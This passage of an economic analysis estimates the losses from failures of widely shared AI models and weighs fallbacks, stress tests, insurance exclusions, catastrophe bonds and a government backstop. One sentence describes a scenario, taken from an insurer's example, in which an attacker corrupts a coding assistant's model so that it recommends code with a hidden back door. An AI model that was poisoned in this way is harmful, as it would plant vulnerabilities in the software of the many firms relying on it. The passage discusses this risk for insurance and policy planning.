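The next step is to estimate how much of this depends on one supplier. Of Ramp's businesses, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Anthropic's customers make up 79 percent of the businesses that paid for any AI, though many of them also use other suppliers. On OpenRouter, the largest supplier had only 19 percent of the traffic. If the supplier's share is 20, 40 or 80 percent, $r$ is about 1.3, 2.5 or 5 percent. These values are an eighth of the illustrative ones, but the highest is still about four times the lowest.

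They may also be too low, because workers can report only the AI they know they are using, which leaves out much of the AI that runs inside other software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's figures have the same gap. If this hidden AI supported as much additional output as the reported AI does, every loss estimate would double.

Setting $r$ to a supplier's share is appropriate for an outage that hits all of its models. On November 23, 2026, for example, errors affected Claude Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). How often this happens depends on the company. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that OpenAI's services isolate failures better than Anthropic's. For a faulty update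 to a single model, $r$ should be smaller.

### What users lose without it

Many firms already have a second supplier. In Ramp's data, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must pay both. Those businesses make up at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers, leaving at most 36 percent without an OpenAI contract.

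More than 36 percent could be in trouble, because few firms may have tested the switch. Pandey and Singh (2026) point out in *ContinuityBench* that simple switching software keeps a service running but silently drops the history of each conversation, so the second model starts without that context. There seem to be no data on how many switches succeed, so the range for $f$ has to stay at 10 to 60 percent.

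There is more evidence on $h$, the share of output lost. The survey behind the 6.3 percent figure also found that AI saved 2.2 percent of work hours. If the same work would have taken those extra hours without AI, then losing the AI reduces output in the assisted hours by

$$\frac{2.2}{6.3 + 2.2} \approx 26\%$$

Software development gives a similar figure if output is measured in releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that autonomous coding agents increased code changes by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Going back to working without them would cut code changes by 64 percent and releases by 23 percent.

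Both calculations assume that people can return to their old way of working at once. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 tested this assumption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. A later version of the same research, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), instead found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output and only small declines in their routine work.

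People relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now. METR (2026) considered a new experiment on programmers' productivity unreliable because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. The people who would lose most from an outage may therefore be missing from the data. The evidence supports 25 percent as a middle value for $h$, with 10 to 50 percent still a reasonable range.

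### How long the failure lasts

Records of AI incidents are public and numerous, but their lengths can be misleading. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident of almost 165 hours. Claude's add-in for Microsoft Office had disappeared for some people with personal accounts, but the main service was unaffected. Averaging this incident with the previous day's 78-minute failure would give 83 hours, which is not close to the length of either.

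IsDown (2026) counted 55 incidents at Anthropic in February 2026, with an average length of 307 minutes. They add up to 282 hours, or 42 percent of the month. But Notebookcheck (2026) put Claude's actual downtime at 13 hours over the 90 days to early September, and ChatGPT's at 8. The periods differ, but most of the gap is probably because status pages record minor faults as well as outages.

Internal records include some much longer incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* covers 156 severe incidents at Microsoft. A quarter of those in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. However, 96 percent of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests. A catastrophe would have to be both long and widespread, and the study doesn't report how long the six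 wider incidents lasted.

Based on these records, an outage might last 0.05 days at the low end (the failure of November 23), 0.2 days in the middle (IsDown's average) or 2 days at the high end (the 49 hours at Microsoft). An outage of 20 days is also possible, since the withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted for weeks.

Wrong answers are a separate problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified 14.5 percent of severe AI incidents at Microsoft as invalid output. People, not automatic monitors, detected 38.3 percent of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other cloud services. The AI incidents also took 72 percent longer on average to bring under control, but Microsoft withheld the times, so we can't calculate $d$ from these figures.

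The loss from wrong answers also depends on how much work runs without human review, which no official survey seems to measure. The closest figure comes from the Census research, in which 66 percent of firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks. That figure doesn't show how closely people check the AI's answers.

### The estimate with better inputs

The table replaces the illustrative values where data exist. The outage version uses the new values for reliance and duration. The version for wrong answers uses only those for reliance, because the duration of such faults is still a guess.

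| Version | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs illustrative | $26 million | $4.3 billion | $384 billion |
| Outage | $0.7 million | $54 million | $4.8 billion |
| Wrong answers | $3.4 million | $540 million | $48 billion |

The middle estimate for an outage is 80 times smaller than the illustrative one, because the reliance input is 8 times smaller and the duration input is 10 times smaller. If the inputs are independent, the 90 percent range is about $6 million to $580 million, which still spans a factor of about 100. The data have therefore lowered the estimate much more than they have reduced its uncertainty.

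The annual chance of 1 percent does not fit the outage version, since outages of a few hours happen every month. Claude's 13 hours of ordinary downtime in 90 days equal about 2.2 days a year. At the middle estimate of 270 million dollars a day, that would cost the United States about 600 million dollars a year. The true cost could be lower, because firms catch up on delayed work, or higher, because the loss model spreads output evenly over 24 hours and many outages happen during office hours. Researchers could check this prediction by asking firms after each outage how much they lost.

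The expected loss from a rare, long failure cannot be checked in that way. The range of 0.1 to 5 percent for its yearly probability is a guess, and three years without a catastrophe are too few to narrow it much. Even the rate of ordinary disruptions is unstable. ICT Business reports that days with a strong signal of disruption at four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Even if the guessed ranges are right, sampling the probability along with the other illustrative inputs gives an expected loss between $0.9 million and $580 million a year, so no single figure from this model is a credible estimate of the expected loss.

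### What a fallback would save

The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating dollar losses, because inputs that a safeguard doesn't change cancel out. Suppose every firm had a fallback that restored normal work after 2 days of a 20-day failure. In the illustrative high case, the loss would fall from 384 billion to 38 billion dollars, and the expected annual loss from 19 billion to 1.9 billion. The dollar amounts are only as reliable as the inputs, but the 90 percent reduction is the same for any values of $r$, $f$, $h$ and $m$.

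Real fallbacks would reduce the loss by less. If only half of the affected firms had a perfect fallback, the loss would be 211 billion dollars. If all of them had one that recovered only 80 percent of the lost output, the loss would be about 108 billion. Halving the share of users whose process fails, perhaps by testing a second supplier, would reduce the loss to 192 billion. Of these three options, a partial fallback at every firm would therefore save the most.

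The savings also depend on the type of fallback. Notebookcheck recommends a smaller model that runs on the user's own hardware rather than a second subscription. A local model is less capable, but it would be available within minutes. A manual fallback that takes 2 days to organize would save nothing in any of the three outage cases, because the longest lasts 2 days.

Protection against short outages could easily be worth more on average than protection against long ones. A perfect instant substitute for Claude would avoid about 2.2 days of lost service a year. If a 20-day failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the slower fallback would avoid 18 of those 20 days, or an average of 0.18 days a year. At 5 percent, it would avoid 0.9 days a year. The slower fallback is still the better choice for a firm that can't afford both and could survive a few bad afternoons but not three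 weeks without AI.

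## What such estimates can be used for

The sixth premise is that a loss estimate is reliable enough for its intended use. The outage estimate above ranges from $6 million to $580 million. That range is far too wide to set an insurance premium, but a firm could still use the same formula to choose between two backup plans. The table lists four uses, starting with the one that needs the most accuracy.

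| Use | What the user has to know | What happens if the probability is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a price | The average loss per year | The price is wrong in the same proportion |
| Setting capital | The loss at a chosen rarity, such as 1 in 200 years | The insurer holds too much or too little, unless its policies cap the loss |
| Stress testing | Who would lose what in a given event | The losses stay the same, but the event may be too mild or too extreme to be worth testing |
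| Choosing safeguards | Whether the avoided losses exceed the cost | Nothing, unless the error reverses the answer |

### Prices, capital and policy limits

The guessed yearly probability of a rare, long AI failure ranges from 0.1 to 5 percent. An insurer that based its premiums on 0.1 percent when the true figure was 5 percent would collect a fiftieth of what it needed.

The capital an insurer needs also depends on probability, because the insurer has to know which loss is the 200-year loss. But the insurer can avoid this problem by limiting what its policies pay. The reinsurer Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies and 150 million dollars a year in premiums. Ordinary incidents lead to about 200 claims a year, averaging 250,000 dollars each, which the insurer can price from its own records. However, 4,000 of its customers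 use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker corrupted the underlying model so that it recommended code with a hidden back door, all 4,000 could claim at once, and no past claims show how likely this is.

If 4,000 customers use the assistant and each policy pays up to 2 million dollars, the insurer could lose 8 billion. A clause that limits payments for shared software failures to 100,000 dollars per policy reduces this to 400 million. Adding 50 million for ordinary claims brings the total to 450 million, which is three times the year's premiums and roughly the level at which many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying. This calculation uses only counts and dollar limits. An insurer that didn't know which customers used the assistant would have to assume that all 10,000 did, and prepare for 1 billion dollars instead of 400 million.

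The limit protects the insurer but doesn't reduce the damage. In the worst case, customers would bear 7.6 billion dollars in losses that their old policies would have covered.

### Assuming the event happens

In a stress test, analysts assume that an event happens and work out who could not cope. Lloyd's uses disaster scenarios this way. An insurer can apply each of the three variants of the Helios solar storm to its own policies and see whether it would survive, without deciding which variant is most likely.

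A regulator could do the same for AI by assuming that a widely used model is unavailable for three days. Suppose supplier registers and follow-up questions show that twelve banks use the model to screen payments. Without it, nine could screen by hand for one day and three could not screen at all. Those three would stop making payments on the first day, and the other nine would stop on the second. This result does not depend on how often such outages happen.

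Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported in January that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run tests of this kind. By April the Bank was testing AI risks with a focus on "herding," in which many traders sell together and deepen a market fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

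Herding is harder to test than an outage because a map of suppliers doesn't show what the AI systems would do. Ross and colleagues found a correlation between AI traders, but a central bank could get better evidence by sending the same fictional market news to the trading systems that firms use and adding up their orders. It would then have to repeat the exercise at the new prices, since the first round of selling might trigger a second.

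*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, examines how AI could create or amplify risks to the whole financial system. They wrote it for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors such risks. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) summarizes the report's recommendation as a measured approach that could include changes to prudential regulation, the rules that keep financial firms solvent. If those changes included requiring extra capital for AI risk, regulators would need much better estimates to set the amount than they need to run a stress test.

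### What New Zealand gets for its money

The New Zealand study by Oughton and colleagues is the clearest example of using a storm model to choose safeguards. The researchers and Transpower, the grid operator, defined an extreme storm that blacks out the worst-hit areas for three days, followed by up to three days of restoration. They assumed that operators or automatic equipment would disconnect transformers before the current destroyed them, so the blackout would not last for months. Without any protection, the storm would cost 0.74 to 1.48 billion New Zealand dollars, depending on the economic method.

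They then tested four protection packages. The cheapest is a plan for switching off selected circuits to reduce the currents. The second adds islanding, which separates parts of the grid, including the aluminum smelter and the power station that supplies it, so they can run on their own. The other two add devices that block the currents and cost 2 million New Zealand dollars each. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, compares each package with the one above it.

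| Package | Cost (NZ$) | Share of loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar | Loss avoided per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | 250,000 | 1% | 28–55 | 28–55 |
| Switching and islanding | 500,000 | 12% | 181–330 | 330–600 |
| The same with 12 blockers | 24.75 million | 56% | 16.5–34.4 | 13–28 |
| The same with 34 blockers | 68.75 million | 68% | 7.3–14.6 | 2–3.5 |

A measure can have a high ratio of benefit to cost and still leave most of the problem unsolved. The switching plan returns at least 28 times its cost, but only because it costs so little, and 99 percent of the loss would remain.

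All these ratios assume that the storm happens. The researchers leave its probability to future work, but a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Let $C$ be the cost of a measure that lasts $T$ years, $B$ the loss it avoids in each storm, and $R$ the storm's return period. On average $T/R$ storms will strike during the measure's life, so it pays for itself if

$$\frac{T}{R}\,B > C, \quad \text{or} \quad R < T\,\frac{B}{C}$$

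Suppose the plans stay useful for 10 years, the blockers last 40, and interest is ignored. With the lowest of the four economic estimates, the switching and islanding plans pay for themselves if the storm comes more often than once in 1,800 years, and the first 12 blockers do if it comes more often than once in about 520 years. The other 22 blockers pay for themselves only if the storm comes at least once in 80 years, or once in 140 years with the highest estimate.

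Defensible estimates of the return period for an extreme storm range from about 50 years to more than 1,000. For New Zealand, the plans are therefore worth paying for under almost any estimate, and the first 12 blockers under many of them. The case for the last 22 is weak unless such storms are frequent, although the published benefit-cost ratio of at least 7.3 for the whole package makes them look like good value. The avoided losses leave out damage to industrial equipment, and including it would strengthen the case for protection somewhat.

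### A fallback at three prices

The same calculation can help a firm choose a fallback for AI. Suppose a firm would lose 20 million dollars in a 20-day failure of its main AI model, and a fallback would prevent 90 percent of that loss, or 18 million dollars. The fallback pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is higher than the fallback's annual cost divided by 18 million dollars.

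| Annual cost of the fallback | Chance of failure at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.06% |
| $200,000 | 1.1% |
| $1 million | 5.6% |

With a range of 0.1 to 5 percent, the firm should buy the cheapest fallback and reject the most expensive one, unless the expensive one also helps in shorter outages. It needs a better estimate only for the middle-priced fallback. Because the range is a guess, an answer close to either end of it deserves little confidence.

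### Excluded, covered or not mentioned

Most insurers have not priced AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND read insurers' filings with US state regulators for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) explains that they sorted insurers into three groups. One excludes AI losses, another expressly covers some of them, and the third and largest has policies that do neither. Romanosky and Robinson inferred the third group by elimination, so its exact size is uncertain.

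When a policy doesn't mention AI, neither the insurer nor the customer can be sure who would pay. The customer might reasonably expect cover, but a court would have to apply wording that predates the technology. Analysts would therefore need to run any AI scenario at least twice, once with the silent policies paying and once without. Romanosky and Robinson also list "legal shock" as a way AI losses could accumulate, in which a ruling exposes many companies to claims for something they were all doing. Such a ruling could also settle how courts read the silent policies.

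Insurance exclusions for AI are spreading quickly. More than 60 US insurers have filed for them in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely for being accused of using it. But insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to apply it.

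John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty." Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Doyle pointed to the very few claims so far and wanted to better understand how the risks aggregate. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI is part of an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money when companies buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

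Their objection is still a good one, because a broad exclusion removes cover not only for the shared failures insurers can't price but also for one firm's ordinary AI mistake, which they could learn to price. A limit like the one in Gen Re's example caps only the shared failures, though insurers would still have to define a shared failure clearly enough to avoid the same arguments about causes.

### Why shared models are the hardest case

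*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers advertise cover for many of the threats, including invented answers, biased decisions and models that become less accurate over time. No product in the comparison covers the combined losses that many insurers' customers would suffer if a foundation model they share failed. The comparison uses mostly public marketing material, so actual policies may cover less than advertised.

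The paper tests each threat against six conditions for private insurance. Failures of a shared model meet two of them, because they occur unpredictably and the insured businesses do not control the developer. The paper rates a third condition, that probability and severity can be assessed, as only partly met, because developers publish incident reports but serious failures are rare. The other three are not met, because losses are not independent, the possible loss has no clear limit while the number of users keeps growing, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay.

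An insurer can create a maximum by contract, as in Gen Re's example, but its customers still need someone to cover the rest.

### Pools and bonds

One proposal is a pool, in which insurers contribute to a common fund that pays for extreme losses. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. A pool works well only if its members do not all have large losses at once. If ten insurers share losses equally and a failure costs only one of them 1 billion dollars, each pays 100 million, but if it costs all ten 1 billion each, each still pays 1 billion. A pool for AI would therefore have to build up money over many years or bring in members whose customers use different models.

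Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. In the proposal from AI Frontiers, AI developers would pay investors a yearly return on a fund, and the investors would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a return of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid 10 million dollars a year, they would support a fund of 350 to 500 million dollars.

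The bond can work even with a poor estimate of the probability because the return is five to seven times the expected loss. Investors would break even on average if the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wiped out the whole fund were 10 to 14 percent. But the developers would pay 50 million dollars a year for cover with an expected payout of 7 to 10 million. The fund would also be small, less than a tenth of the 5.4 billion dollars that Parametrix estimated for Fortune 500 companies' direct losses in the CrowdStrike outage.

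Choosing what triggers the payout is difficult. Waiting for courts to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an outage longer than 24 hours, would allow quick payment but would miss losses from a model that stayed online but gave wrong answers. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which developer was responsible, but it would give each developer less reason to be careful. An AI catastrophe would probably also make AI companies' shares fall, so investors might lose money on the bonds and the shares at once. Hurricanes mostly don't have this effect, which is part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds.

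### A backstop modeled on nuclear liability

A government could cover larger losses than a pool or a bond. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made it possible to insure American nuclear power plants. Under this approach, each company first pays a fixed amount through its own insurance or funds. The whole industry contributes to a second layer after an accident, and the federal government backs both layers. For AI, CSIS cites a sketch in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that puts about 500 million dollars in the first layer and tens of billions in the second.

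In the worked example, the high estimate for an AI outage was 4.8 billion dollars, which would fall within the first two layers even if insurance covered all of it. The high estimate for wrong answers was 48 billion, so if the industry layer were 20 billion, the government would have to pay up to 27.5 billion.

Nuclear accidents are much easier to define than AI failures. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in every industry. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance which failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about 1.4 billion dollars in losses from the NotPetya malware, which the insurers said fell under an exclusion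 for acts of war, and settled only in January 2024.

### Whether a backstop rewards carelessness

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates it as highest for a government backstop. CSIS also cites evidence of moral hazard in the US terrorism insurance program, where the government shares extreme losses. Insurers in that program pay a deductible first, as AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains, but CSIS prefers the nuclear model because it uses the industry's own money before the government's.

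Suppose a developer could spend $100 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion failure from 2 to 1 percent. The spending would avoid $1 billion a year in expected losses. If the developer had to pay only the first $500 million of any failure, it would save $5 million a year on average and would have no financial reason to spend the money. If it also had to pay a fifth of a $20 billion industry layer, its average saving would rise to $45 million a year, still less than the $100 million cost.

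The other developers, however, would together save 160 million dollars a year because they pay the rest of the industry layer. The industry would save 205 million by spending 100 million, so it would have good reason to make the precaution a condition of membership. The layers therefore reduce moral hazard mainly if the companies can inspect one another or rely on someone else to do it. CSIS proposes licensed independent auditors for AI. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the paper.

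Even without a backstop, developers have limited reason to be careful. OpenAI's standard business terms generally cap what it owes a customer at twelve months of that customer's fees, and other developers have comparable terms. Most of the loss from a shared failure would therefore fall on customers and their insurers. A backstop could make developers pay more than they would now if it required them to contribute. If it only reimbursed the customers' insurers, developers' incentives would stay about as weak as before.

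Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some AI liability and specialized cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But the size of the 200-year loss in cyber insurance remains unsettled despite that market's growth, and a thriving market for AI policies could increase insurers' accumulated exposure to one shared model.

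CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out, but this counts only the payouts. A government that promises to cover a 1-in-200 annual chance of a $27.5 billion bill takes on an expected cost of about $138 million a year, even if the bill never comes. To charge the industry for that promise, Congress would need an estimate of the probability, which insurers lack. CSIS's first recommendation is therefore a national database of AI incidents, including confidential reports like those pilots file about near misses.
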